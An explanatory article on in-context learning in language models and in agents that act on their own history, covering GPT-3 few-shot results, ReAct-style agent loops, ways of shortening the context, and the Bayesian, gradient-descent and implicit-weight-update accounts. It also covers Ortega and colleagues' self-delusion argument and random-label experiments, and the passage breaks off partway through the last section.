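# In-context learning in language models and in agents that act on their own history

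## In-context learning and the agent loop

In-context learning is a change in a language model's behaviour that comes from information in its prompt (the text that a user or a program gives it), without any change to the model itself. If a prompt contains three sentences with their translations, followed by a fourth sentence without one, the model will tend to translate the fourth in the same manner. The effect disappears when the three examples are removed from the prompt.

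In-context learning also operates when a language model runs as an agent. A program calls the model in a loop. On each call, the model writes an action, and the program carries it out and adds both the action and its result to the prompt for the next call. After a few dozen steps, most of the prompt is a record of what the agent did, and every new choice depends on that record. The agent might use the record to do better, but it might also copy an earlier mistake from it.

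### Weights, tokens and the context window

A language model takes in text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. To produce a sentence, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. The model's weights are the numbers that determine how it computes the probabilities from the text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights.

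Most language models combine tokens through a calculation called attention. For each position in the text, the model computes how much every earlier token matters and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion. A word near the top of a prompt can therefore affect the output thousands of tokens later, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length.

A model's context window is the most text it can take in at one time. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, or about 1,400 English words. Five years later, in *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) ran agents on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which has a one-million-token window. Text outside the window has no effect on the output unless a program puts it back in.

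Training sets the weights. The model predicts the next token of a real document, and the training program measures the error. The program then computes the gradient, which shows how to change each weight to reduce the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly in that direction. OpenAI repeated this over 300 billion tokens for GPT-3. Fine-tuning is the same procedure on a smaller set of examples for one task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands. When a model processes a prompt, its weights stay fixed, and the prompt affects only the temporary numbers that the model computes to predict the next token. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) makes the same distinction between fine-tuning, which updates the model through gradients, and in-context learning, which needs no update.

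### Few-shot prompting in GPT-3

Brown and colleagues wanted to know how far a model could get on a new task without fine-tuning. They compared three kinds of prompt: an instruction alone ("zero-shot"), an instruction with one worked example ("one-shot"), and as many examples as would fit in the window, usually 10 to 100 ("few-shot"). In one of their tasks the model has to recover a word after someone has put a random symbol or space between its letters. A short few-shot prompt for it could look like this (the "succession" line is their example, the rest is made up to match):

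```
Remove the extra symbols and write the word.
s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n = succession
g,a.r/d!e n = garden
w!i/n.t e,r = winter
p/l.a!n e.t =
```

The model only continues the text, and if it has picked up the pattern, the most likely continuation is "planet". With the same weights throughout, GPT-3 got 8% of such words right from an instruction alone, 45% with one example and about 67% with a hundred.

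That looks like learning, and Brown and colleagues thought it probably was, because such an artificial task seemed unlikely to occur in the training data, though they could not confirm this. Some of their other results suggest something more modest. GPT-3's accuracy at reading words spelled backwards stayed below 1% however many examples it was given. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, accuracy was 76.2% with no examples, fell to 72.5% with one and rose to 86.4% with several. They attributed the rise to format, because the examples show that the answer must be exactly one word, which a model that merely continues text can't otherwise infer. A model that translates French after a few examples must have learned its French in training.

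"Learning" here can mean anything from picking up a new rule to recognising which familiar task the prompt contains. Brown and colleagues left open where GPT-3 sat on that range, and chose their terms to be neutral about it. The definition at the top of this section is also neutral, since it requires only that the prompt changed the behaviour while the weights stayed fixed.

### From a prompt to a loop

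An agent needs a little notation. Let $h_t$ be the history at step $t$: the instructions, followed by all the actions so far and their results. A policy, $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$, gives the probability of each possible next action $a_t$ given that history. One step of the loop is then

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus (a_t, o_t)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $o_t$ is the result (the "observation") that follows the action, and $\oplus$ means adding text to the end. The symbol $\sim$ means that the program draws the action from the probabilities, so the same history can lead to different actions on different runs. Note that $\theta$ has no time index. The weights at step 500 are the weights at step 1, and if the agent behaves differently in the same situation, apart from the luck of the draw, the history is the only place the difference can come from.

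*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes an influential version of this loop, in which the model may write a line of reasoning before it acts, and that reasoning is also added to the history. *OLIVIA* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) likewise appends new material to the end of the history for agents of this type. The notation in *ReAcTree* (2025) separates the fixed part of the prompt (instructions and worked examples) from the part that grows.

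One run in Yao and colleagues' paper shows the loop. PaLM-540B, a Google model with frozen weights, has to use Wikipedia to check the claim that Soyuz was part of the American space program. Soyuz was a Soviet program, so the right answer is "refutes".

At the first step, $h_1$ holds the instructions, three worked examples written by people, and the claim. The model writes that it needs to look up Soyuz, then searches for "Soyuz". The returned text begins by explaining that the word is a transliteration.

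The second prompt, $h_2$, is $h_1$ plus that reasoning, search and unhelpful text. The model writes that the text has nothing on the American space program and searches for "American space program". The search returns a passage on space policy.

By the third step, $h_3$ contains two searches and their results, neither of which settles the claim. The model writes that the second result doesn't mention Soyuz, adds "I am not sure if this claim is true or not", and finishes with the wrong verdict, "not enough info". The "I am not sure" sentence appears word for word in one of the three human-written examples, which ends with the same verdict. One run can't show that the model copied the example, but it does show that an agent's prompt contains both human-written examples and the agent's own history.

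They differ in who chose them. For the GPT-3 tests, the experimenters drew examples at random from a data set with correct answers attached, and nothing GPT-3 did could alter what was in the prompt. The two failed searches are in $h_3$ because the model made them. Had it searched at the second step for the Soyuz spacecraft, the third prompt would probably have contained a sentence about the Soviet Union. In symbols, the probability of ending up with a given history after $T$ steps is

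$$P(h_{T+1} \mid h_1) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\; E(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)$$

where $E$ is the environment's rule for producing results. The policy appears inside the formula for its own later input. With few-shot examples it does not.

An agent gets evidence only about the actions it took, so its history lacks any about good options it never tried. Its errors also stay in the prompt, which it uses to infer what to do next. Yao and colleagues found that the model often failed by repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. They counted this among the reasoning errors, which made up 47% of the failed runs they labelled by hand on a question-answering task. A reader cannot tell from such a transcript whether the model is imitating its own earlier text or is stuck on a hard problem and arriving at the same bad idea each time.

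### How much of the history reaches the prompt

So far $h_t$ has meant the full transcript. It keeps everything, but with every step it gets longer and takes more compute to process, and eventually it reaches the limit of the context window. Most working systems therefore have the model act on a shortened version of $h_t$, and what they cut limits what the agent can learn from.

The simplest way to shorten the transcript is a sliding window, which keeps the last few steps and drops the rest, including the agent's reasons for its early actions. A less drastic variant, which Lindenbauer and colleagues call observation masking, keeps all the reasoning and actions but replaces results older than, say, ten steps with a placeholder noting that some lines are missing. The agent can still tell that it opened a file, but not what the file contained. Masking removes many tokens in software work, where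 results made up about 84% of the tokens in an average step, though the transcript still grows, at a slower rate.

Summarising old steps limits the length of the history. In the version that Lindenbauer and colleagues tested, a model condenses 21 old steps at a time into a running summary and leaves the latest 10 untouched. Anything the model leaves out is lost from the history, and the omission is hard to repair because later summaries build on earlier ones. The history is also self-produced in two ways, since the agent generates both the actions and the summary of them.

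The last method is to keep notes outside the prompt and bring them back when they seem relevant. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers developers tools for all three methods: summaries, the clearing of old results, and written notes that persist across sessions. With notes, the agent loses anything it did not write down or fails to retrieve. Notes also raise the separate problem of memory stored between tasks.

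Lindenbauer and colleagues compared the first three forms of history on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. The figures are percentages of problems solved, with margins of error of 3 to 4.5 percentage points.

| Model | Full transcript | Old results masked | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0 | 15.0 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning mode | 23.0 | 24.6 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4 | 54.8 | 53.8 |
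| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8 | 35.6 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning mode | 40.4 | 36.4 | 31.4 |

(In reasoning mode, a model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers.) In four of the five rows, the agent does about as well without most of its old results as with them, and both methods cut the cost roughly in half in every row but the second. The exception is the last row, where Gemini lost four points under masking and nine under summaries, both statistically significant losses. The models date from 2025, and the tasks suit masking unusually well because the results are long and quickly become outdated. In a task where each result is a single number that still matters a hundred steps later, masking would remove data the agent needs.

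Summaries also changed how long the agents ran. Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning mode averaged 52 steps with summaries, 50 with the full transcript and 44 with masking. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that a summary obscures the signs of failure that would otherwise lead an agent to stop. That is plausible, but they did not test it directly, and with Qwen3-32B it was masking that made the runs longer.

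### Bandits and regret

Researchers often use a simplified task called a bandit to measure whether an agent learns from its own results. In each round, the agent picks one of several options with different average rewards, without knowing the averages. It then sees the reward for only the option it picked.

Every round poses the same dilemma. Exploration means trying an option in order to learn about it; exploitation means taking the one that looks best so far. The usual score is regret, the reward lost by not always choosing the best option:

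$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}\right)$$

Here $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best option, and $\mu_{a_t}$ is the average reward of the option chosen in round $t$. Because the formula uses averages, an agent does not get credit for lucky rewards.

An agent can press one of two buttons each round. One pays a coin 60% of the time and the other 40% of the time. The agent tries each once, then always presses the one with the higher success rate so far. With probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, the good button fails on its single trial and the bad one pays. The good button's success rate is then zero and the bad one's always stays above zero, so the agent never returns to the good button. After 100 rounds its regret, the expected number of coins lost by not always pressing the good button, is 99 × 0.2 = 19.8, and it keeps rising by 0.2 a round. An agent that explored a little more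 would lose some coins early, but its regret would then level off. The unlucky agent's history is accurate but lacks the evidence that a different choice would have produced.

Yu and colleagues argue that each step of an ordinary tool-using agent resembles a round of a contextual bandit, a bandit in which the agent gets some information about the situation before it chooses. They say prompting alone gives the model no systematic way to explore, so they attach a small trainable layer that adds a bonus for uncertain actions. That layer learns by updating its own parameters, so it isn't doing in-context learning. Whether a model can explore well enough using only its history is an empirical question. The resemblance is also limited because a real agent's action changes the situation it faces next, which doesn't happen in a bandit.

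### Kinds of evidence

Mathematical work on learning from a prompt derives what a simplified model could infer from a known source of data. It can establish what fixed weights allow in principle, but not what a particular commercial model does. In experiments with examples in the prompt, the experimenter controls the data, so a change in the answer can be attributed to a change in the examples' labels, order or number. In bandit experiments, the model's own choices determine what data it gets, and the experiments test whether it explores enough to find the best option.

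In all of these, it is hard to tell whether a bad history caused later errors or a hard situation caused both. Experimenters separate the two by writing or editing the history themselves and holding the task constant, which can show whether a past error makes another more likely. Related experiments test whether a model sticks to an earlier choice after the evidence no longer favors it. Training experiments change the weights to find out whether a model can get better at using a history, then test it with the new weights fixed. Tests of stored memory carry text from one task to another and measure whether it improves performance on the later task.

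Observations of long runs come closest to how people use agents, but they offer the least control. The task, the tools and the history all change together, so when an agent goes wrong after several hundred steps, there is usually more than one possible explanation.

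## Mathematical accounts of learning from a prompt

A model with fixed weights can still behave like one that learns, because the calculation its weights define takes the whole prompt as input. Theorists have described this calculation as inference about which task the prompt contains, as gradient descent inside the attention layers, and as a temporary change to the weights. All three accounts treat the prompt as coming from outside the model. But an agent writes part of its own prompt, and separate theoretical work shows how this can make the same calculation give wrong results.

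### Inference about a hidden task

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes that a language model learns from a prompt by the same kind of inference it uses to continue a document. The paper assumes that every training document has a hidden property, called a concept, that determines which tokens tend to follow which. To continue a document well, the model has to infer its concept. For example, a biography of a scientist usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, so a model predicts the next word better if it can infer from the opening lines that the page is a biography. A prompt full of examples poses the same problem, except that the model has to infer the task.

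Let $z$ stand for the hidden task. The probability of an answer $y$ is then

$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{z} p(y \mid z, \text{prompt})\; p(z \mid \text{prompt})$$

This is the posterior predictive formula. Xie and colleagues write it as an integral to allow for a continuous range of tasks. The first factor is the probability of the answer if the task were $z$. The second is the probability of that task given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to $p(\text{prompt} \mid z)\,p(z)$, the probability that the task would produce this prompt times the probability of the task before seeing the prompt.

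Xie and colleagues use the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", then "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then "Marie Curie was". With invented numbers, suppose that sentences of this form state an occupation four times as often as a nationality, so the nationality task starts with a probability of 20%. Suppose also that a nationality follows the name with probability 0.8 under the nationality task and 0.1 under the occupation task. Each example then multiplies the odds in favour of the nationality task by 8.

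| Examples in the prompt | Odds, nationality to occupation | Probability of the nationality task | Probability that a nationality comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 4 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 128 to 1 | 0.99 | 0.79 |

The same rule produces very different predictions across the rows. The predictions level off at 0.8 because the examples can identify the task but can't make it more predictable.

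Real prompts are messier, because a list of examples is an odd document. In a biography "German" would lead on to an occupation, and almost never to "Mahatma Gandhi". The jumps between examples are improbable under every task, and they could by accident favour a wrong one. Xie and colleagues' main theorem states when the evidence in the examples outweighs this noise. If $z^*$ is the true task and each example has $k$ tokens, every wrong task $z$ must satisfy

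$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(z^* \,\|\, z) \;>\; \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}_j$ (a Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how strongly, on average, the $j$-th token of an example favours the true task over $z$. The two terms on the right are upper bounds on the misleading evidence from the abrupt start of an example and from the separator before it. If the condition holds, the odds against each wrong task grow exponentially with the number of examples, and in the limit the model's answers are as accurate as those of a predictor that knew the task. If some tasks are too similar to tell apart, the expected error still falls as the examples get longer. This predicts that the inputs themselves help to identify the task, in addition to their pairing with answers.

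*The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes several successors to Xie and colleagues' paper. One of them gives an upper bound of $\log(N)/\tau$ on the error of such an inference, where $N$ is the number of possible tasks and $\tau$ is the length of the prompt. Going from a thousand possible tasks to a million only doubles that bound.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that the training documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes that step between unseen states and emit a token at each one. The true task must be among the concepts in the training data, and the model must reproduce the probabilities of that data exactly. When Xie and colleagues trained small networks on synthetic text of this kind, accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts. But larger networks did better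 than smaller ones with the same training loss, which the theory can't explain because it assumes a perfectly fitted model.

This theory assumes that the task was already in the training data, but it can describe learning as well as recognition, a distinction that Brown and colleagues left open for GPT-3. Which one it describes depends on how large the set of tasks is. Inferring $z$ is recognition when $z$ ranges over three familiar tasks. The same formula applies when $z$ can be the slope of any straight line, and a statistician would call inferring that slope from a few points learning.

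Researchers can also test directly whether real models follow Bayes' rule. The test uses a set of examples whose order carries no information. The predictor draws one more example from its own predictions and adds it to the prompt. Its next prediction may change, but for a Bayesian predictor the average over all possible draws must equal the prediction it had before, because an example it generated itself adds no information about the world. This is called the martingale property. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence from other researchers that language models violate this property, which led those researchers to conclude that in-context learning isn't Bayesian. A model could still be roughly Bayesian and fail an exact test, so Bayes' rule is better read as describing what a good predictor would do than what a given model does.

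### Gradient descent inside an attention layer

Xie and colleagues' theory covers which answer the model should give, but not how a stack of attention layers could compute it. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) showed one way for a simple case, using gradient descent, the procedure that normally trains a model. They chose weights that make one attention layer do the same thing as one step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt.

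The simple case is regression, where each example is a pair of numbers and the task is to find the line $y = wx$ that relates them. Take the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), and start with the slope $w = 0$. The loss is the mean of half the squared errors:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w x_i - y_i)^2$$

With $w = 0$, the errors are −2 and −4. The gradient is the mean of each error times its input, (−2 × 1 − 4 × 2)/2 = −5. A descent step subtracts $\eta$ times the gradient, where $\eta$ is the step size, here 0.4. The new slope is 0 − 0.4 × (−5) = 2, so the prediction for the input 3 is 6.

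An attention layer can get to 6 without ever writing down a slope. For each token $i$ in the prompt, the layer computes a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, and for the current token it computes a query $q$. The product of key and query determines how much that token counts. In the simplified version that von Oswald and colleagues used, called linear attention, the output is just the weighted sum $\sum_i v_i\,(k_i \cdot q)$, times a fixed matrix. Now write out the prediction after one descent step from zero, for a new input $x_q$:

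$$\hat{y} = \left(\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i} y_i x_i\right) x_q = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i} y_i\,(x_i\, x_q)$$

The right-hand side is linear attention, with the inputs as keys, the answers as values and the new input as the query. In numbers, it is 0.2 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 0.2 × 30 = 6. Moving one bracket turns a learning step into an attention step. (In von Oswald and colleagues' version the layer produces −6 and a final step flips the sign.)

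The layer also updates the example tokens, replacing each answer with the error that remains after the step. With a step size of 0.4, both errors are zero. With 0.2, the first layer would predict 3 and leave errors of 1 and 2, and a second layer would use those errors to add 1.5, for a prediction of 4.5. Each layer performs one descent step, so adding layers corresponds to training for more steps.

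The step size is fixed in the weights, so training has to settle on a value that suits typical prompts. The value of 0.4 happened to suit the earlier example. For the examples (1, 2) and (3, 6), which also lie on the line y = 2x, the gradient at zero is −10, so the same step size gives a slope of 4. The prediction for 3 is then 12, twice the right answer.

Several results support this account within its simplified setting. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) proves that a single linear attention layer can do no better than one step of gradient descent. A transformer, the design behind most language models, is a stack of blocks that each contain an attention layer. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) shows that the best weights for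 a linear transformer rescale the step in each direction to suit the typical inputs, according to the summary of its theorem in Ott's master's thesis, *Context Collapse* (2025). Akyürek and colleagues had independently built a descent step out of several ordinary layers, although von Oswald and colleagues point out that training may not find those weights. Von Oswald and colleagues' own one-layer solution did appear in small transformers that they trained on regression tasks.

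Ott also notes that Akyürek and colleagues matched transformers to ridge regression, which gives a way to compare gradient descent with Bayesian inference. Ridge regression is the Bayesian answer when the prior favors slopes near zero and the answers contain random noise. If the prior and the noise have equal variance, the slope is the sum of the products $x_i y_i$ divided by one plus the sum of the squares $x_i^2$. For (1, 2) and (2, 4) that is 10/6, and the prediction for 3 is 5. A descent step of size 1/3 from zero also predicts 5, so someone who observed only that output could not tell which method the model had used. For (1, 2) and (3, 6), the Bayesian prediction is about 5.5, while the same descent step predicts 10. The two accounts therefore aren't always rivals, and where they differ, it takes varied prompts to tell them apart.

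It is much less clear how far this carries over to language models. Ordinary attention passes its weights through a function called softmax, which makes them positive and has them sum to one, so the output is an average of the values. An average of 2 and 4 cannot be 6 without further rescaling. The construction also packs each input and its answer into a single token, while a real prompt spreads them over several, though von Oswald and colleagues present evidence that earlier layers can learn to do the packing. For most language tasks, nobody has identified the numbers $x$ and $y$, or the loss that the layers would be reducing. *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* (2025) questions whether plain self-attention suits in-context learning of general tasks. Von Oswald and colleagues present gradient descent in language models as a hypothesis, and expect their results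 on linear attention to explain only a limited part of what happens.

### The prompt as a temporary change of weights

In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) drop nearly all of these restrictions. They allow ordinary attention and any prompt, and ask what change to the weights would have the same effect as the prompt.

In a transformer block, the output of the attention layer goes into a small neural network, whose first operation is to multiply it by a matrix of weights $W$. Let $x$ be the current token and $C$ the rest of the prompt. The attention layer outputs $A(C, x)$ with the prompt and $A(x)$ without it, and the difference $\Delta A = A(C, x) - A(x)$ is everything that the prompt contributes at this point. The aim is a patch $\Delta W$ such that the patched matrix does to $A(x)$ what the original matrix does to $A(C, x)$:

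$$(W + \Delta W)\,A(x) = W A(C, x) = W A(x) + W \Delta A$$

Subtracting $W A(x)$ from both sides leaves $\Delta W A(x) = W \Delta A$. Many matrices satisfy this equation. The smallest of them, by the sum of its squared entries, is

$$\Delta W = \frac{W(\Delta A)\,A(x)^{T}}{\lVert A(x)\rVert^{2}}$$

Multiplying the patch by $A(x)$ on the right confirms this, because $A(x)^T A(x)$ equals $\lVert A(x)\rVert^2$, which cancels the denominator and leaves $W\Delta A$. This requires only that $A(x)$ isn't zero. The patch is a column times a row, so it has rank one, the lowest rank a nonzero change to a matrix can have.

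For a small case, let $W$ be the identity matrix, $A(x) = (1, 2)$ and $A(C, x) = (2, 1)$. Then $\Delta A = (1, -1)$, $\lVert A(x)\rVert^2 = 5$, and

$$\Delta W = \frac{1}{5}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ -1 & -2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (W + \Delta W)\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The patched block without the prompt gives the same output as the original block with it. But the patch has to be computed separately for each token. For example, if another token's attention output without the prompt is (2, −1), the patch times this vector is zero, so the patch changes nothing, even if the prompt would have had a large effect on that token.

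The model never computes this weight update, and its weights don't change. Dherin and colleagues call the update implicit because it belongs to a different calculation that would have produced the same output.

The original proof was for a simplified block. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended it to every position in the text, to later blocks and to blocks with layer normalisation (a rescaling step that stabilises the network), and tested it on small regression transformers. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2026) covered the designs in current use, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. A Gemma block multiplies its input by two matrices rather than one, so it needs two rank-one patches. It also needs a change to a list of scaling factors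 to account for the part of the signal that bypasses the small network.

Goldwaser and colleagues then tested the method on the one-billion-weight version of Gemma 3. One prompt was a request for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. At each step, they computed a patch for every layer to replace the prompt and all the words generated so far, ran the patched model without that text, and compared its next token with the original model's. Every token matched with 32-bit numbers, but agreement fell to 87.5% in the coarser 16-bit format common in practice, because the formula for the scaling factors divides by numbers that can be very close to zero. A more stable version of the formula restored 100% agreement.

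This is good evidence that the algebra holds in a real model, but it's weaker evidence about learning than it looks. To find the patch, the program first runs the model with the full prompt and records what each layer produces. It then solves for weights that reproduce those outputs, so the match was guaranteed apart from rounding error.

### Which results the algebra does not guarantee

The same identity holds for a prompt that contains nothing worth learning. Suppose a typing error changes the second regression example from (2, 4) to (2, −3). The attention layer from before now predicts 0.2 × (6 − 18) = −2.4 for the input 3, which is worse than its prediction from the first example alone. A rank-one patch reproduces this answer too, and one would also reproduce the model's output for a page of random characters. Dherin and colleagues note that the result holds even for an untrained model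 with random weights, where there is no learning to describe. The existence of a patch therefore doesn't show whether the model learned something from the prompt or was misled by it.

Dherin and colleagues also show that as tokens enter the prompt, the patches change in a way that has the form of gradient descent. They acknowledge that this form follows algebraically from adding updates together. Any sequence of numbers, such as 3, 7, 2, can be written as gradient descent if the loss can change at every step, because a linear loss with the right slope produces any jump. The claim is therefore informative only when the loss is one that somebody would want to reduce. For linear attention with suitably chosen weights, Dherin and colleagues recover one step of descent on the ordinary squared error, as von Oswald and colleagues did. For ordinary attention, they rely on experiments with a small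 regression transformer, whose patches pointed in much the same direction as the changes from fine-tuning on the same examples. The algebra did not guarantee this similarity, so it is evidence about the model.

A harder test is whether a patch works on inputs other than the one it came from. In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) collected the patches for many inputs under the same instruction and fitted a single fixed patch to all of them. They then removed the instruction and tested the patched Gemma 3 model on new inputs. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

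| Task | Instruction in the prompt | Fixed patch, no instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Add a list of numbers | 100 | 100 |
| Translate French to English | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| Translate Spanish to English | 98.4 | 95.0 |
| Name a country's capital | 79.0 | 47.6 |
| Look up one of 32 invented word pairs | 100 | 91 |

An instruction such as "add these numbers" has a similar effect on every input, so one patch can replace it. A single patch worked much worse for naming capitals, even though the model's weights already contained the facts. The patches for invented word pairs also lost much of their accuracy when Mazzawi and colleagues tested them with a different sentence pattern from the one used to compute the patch. A prompt can therefore act like a small edit to the weights in some tasks, but the exact patch for one token is not stored learning, and the implicit update is lost if a program deletes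 the agent's history.

### An agent's own actions as evidence

The Bayesian formula works when the examples in the prompt come from someone who was doing the task. In an agent's history, many of the examples are the model's own guesses. The DeepMind report *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that a model can go wrong in this situation even if its training and arithmetic are perfect.

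Their argument concerns imitation. A model learns from records of an expert's actions and their results to predict the expert's next action from the record so far. The expert knows the task, but the record doesn't state it. The model still predicts well, because the expert's actions reveal the task. If the expert keeps reaching for the left-hand box, the prize is probably there. Problems arise when a program uses the model to act in the expert's place, by sampling from the model's predictions and adding each sampled action to the record.

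Suppose that there are two equally likely tasks, A and B, and that the expert picks the matching action 90% of the time. The model doesn't know the task, so its first pick is random. Say it picks action A, and suppose that it gets no feedback whatsoever. The model now conditions on a record in which someone picked A:

$$P(\text{task A} \mid \text{picked A}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9$$

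The probability that the model picks A again is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it does, the probability of task A rises to 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99, and the probability of a third A is 0.89. Both probabilities should have stayed at 0.50, because the model has learned nothing about the task. They rose because it treats a coin toss as the choice of a knowledgeable expert.

The model is still following Bayes' rule. Before the first pick, its probability for action A was equally likely to end up at 0.82 or 0.18, and these average to 0.50, as the martingale property requires. The error is in the model's assumption about where the data came from. A long run of such a model looks exactly like an expert working on a randomly drawn task, which is the wrong task half the time.

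The correction is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. The term comes from the theory of causal inference, where $do(a)$ means that someone set the action to $a$ from outside, so the action carries no information about what would normally have caused it. Writing $o$ for the result of the action, the two ways to update are

$$P(z \mid a, o) \propto P(z)\,P(a \mid z)\,P(o \mid z, a), \qquad P(z \mid do(a), o) \propto P(z)\,P(o \mid z, a)$$

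The corrected formula on the right omits the factor $P(a \mid z)$, the probability that an expert on task $z$ would have chosen this action. The action still appears in the last factor, because a result is hard to interpret without knowing which action produced it. The agent can therefore learn from the results of its actions, but not from having chosen them. The two-task example has no results, so the probability of task A and the chance of a repeat both stay at one half.

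Feedback alone did not always clear up the confusion when Ortega and colleagues tested a model on a five-option bandit. The expert picks the best option with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The best option, option 1, pays out 75% of the time, and the rest pay out 25% of the time. In one 20-round run without the correction, the model chose option 3 in 19 rounds and collected five rewards. In another it chose option 2 in 14 rounds, and in a third it settled on option 1. With the correction, the model explored more widely in all three runs and was mostly choosing option 1 by the end.

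The failures didn't help because the uncorrected model treats its own picks as evidence. When it picks option 3, the pick alone multiplies the odds that option 3 is best, against any one rival, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the option then fails, the failure multiplies the odds by 0.25/0.75, or one third, for a net factor of 2. The model therefore becomes more confident in option 3 after a failure, and it can only get away from the option by happening to sample a different one. With the correction, the same failure cuts the odds to a third of their previous value.

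Ortega and colleagues also apply the argument to language models. The people who wrote the training text are in the position of the expert, because they had intentions and knowledge that they did not write down. Ortega and colleagues illustrate the result with an imagined fast-food assistant that says the menu has cheeseburgers, accepts the customer's correction that it has tacos, and then goes back to cheeseburgers the next time the customer asks, with its earlier claim still in the text. Ott's thesis gives the name "context collapse" to a broader worry, that a model's context deteriorates as it generates more text, but its proofs are about retraining models on generated data.

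A language model cannot apply the corrected formula directly, because nobody can write down its $z$ or its $P(a \mid z)$. Ortega and colleagues propose training the model to make the correction. The model samples an action, which goes into the record, and the expert then reveals what they would have done at that point. The training program scores the model on the probability it gave to the expert's action, and never rewards it for predicting its own. This method requires an expert who knows the task and is available during training. Recorded demonstrations aren't enough, because once the model's action differs from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer applies. In 2021 Ortega and colleagues considered learning from recordings alone an open problem.

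Real agents depart from these assumptions in ways that mostly make the error smaller. The coin-toss example has no feedback, whereas a coding agent gets error messages and test results that can reveal the task almost completely. Ortega and colleagues agree that the error should be negligible when observations are that informative, and that it disappears if the expert knew nothing beyond what is in the record. Many of today's agents have also had reinforcement learning on their own attempts, in addition to learning to imitate human text. This training rewards actions for their results and could teach a model to discount its earlier choices. Chat models receive markers that show which text is theirs, so they have the information needed to treat it differently. Whether they do has to be measured, and experiments with altered histories have looked for such self-imitation.

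A model also can't discount every action in its prompt. In Yao and colleagues' Wikipedia run, the model should treat the actions in the human-written examples as evidence about how to do the task, but not its own searches, which appear in the same format.

Shortened histories further complicate the correction, which assumes that the record still contains everything the agent knew when it acted. Suppose an agent reads a file and then edits line 40, and the program later masks the file's contents to save space. The edit is now the best remaining evidence of what the file contained, since the agent chose it after reading the file. A model that treated the edit only as an intervention would lose this information, while one that treated all its past actions as evidence would also rely on the ones that were guesses.

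## Experiments with examples placed in the prompt

Someone other than the model chooses the examples in a few-shot prompt, so the model can't treat its own guesses as an expert's choices. Researchers have changed one property of the examples at a time to test whether examples teach a model a task or only indicate which familiar task to do. Brown and colleagues left this question open for GPT-3.

### Random labels

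If a model learns a task from examples, wrong labels should teach it the wrong task. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested this on 26 data sets in which the model picks from a small set of answers. Some of the tasks were to decide whether a message was hateful or whether two sentences meant the same thing, and others were multiple-choice questions. Each prompt contained 16 examples. In one version the labels were correct, and in another the experimenters drew every label at random from the possible ones. A prompt about film reviews with random labels might begin like this (an invented case):

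```
The plot never gets going. = negative
A warm and funny film. = negative
I wanted my money back. = positive
The best cast in years. =
```

The experiments used six language models, ranging from 774 million weights to GPT-3's 175 billion, and two methods of choosing an answer. The "direct" method picks the label that is most probable given the text. The "channel" method picks the label that makes the text most probable.

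Replacing correct labels with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice tasks. Examples with random labels still generally beat a prompt with no examples, so most of the benefit of examples can't have come from showing which label belongs to which text.

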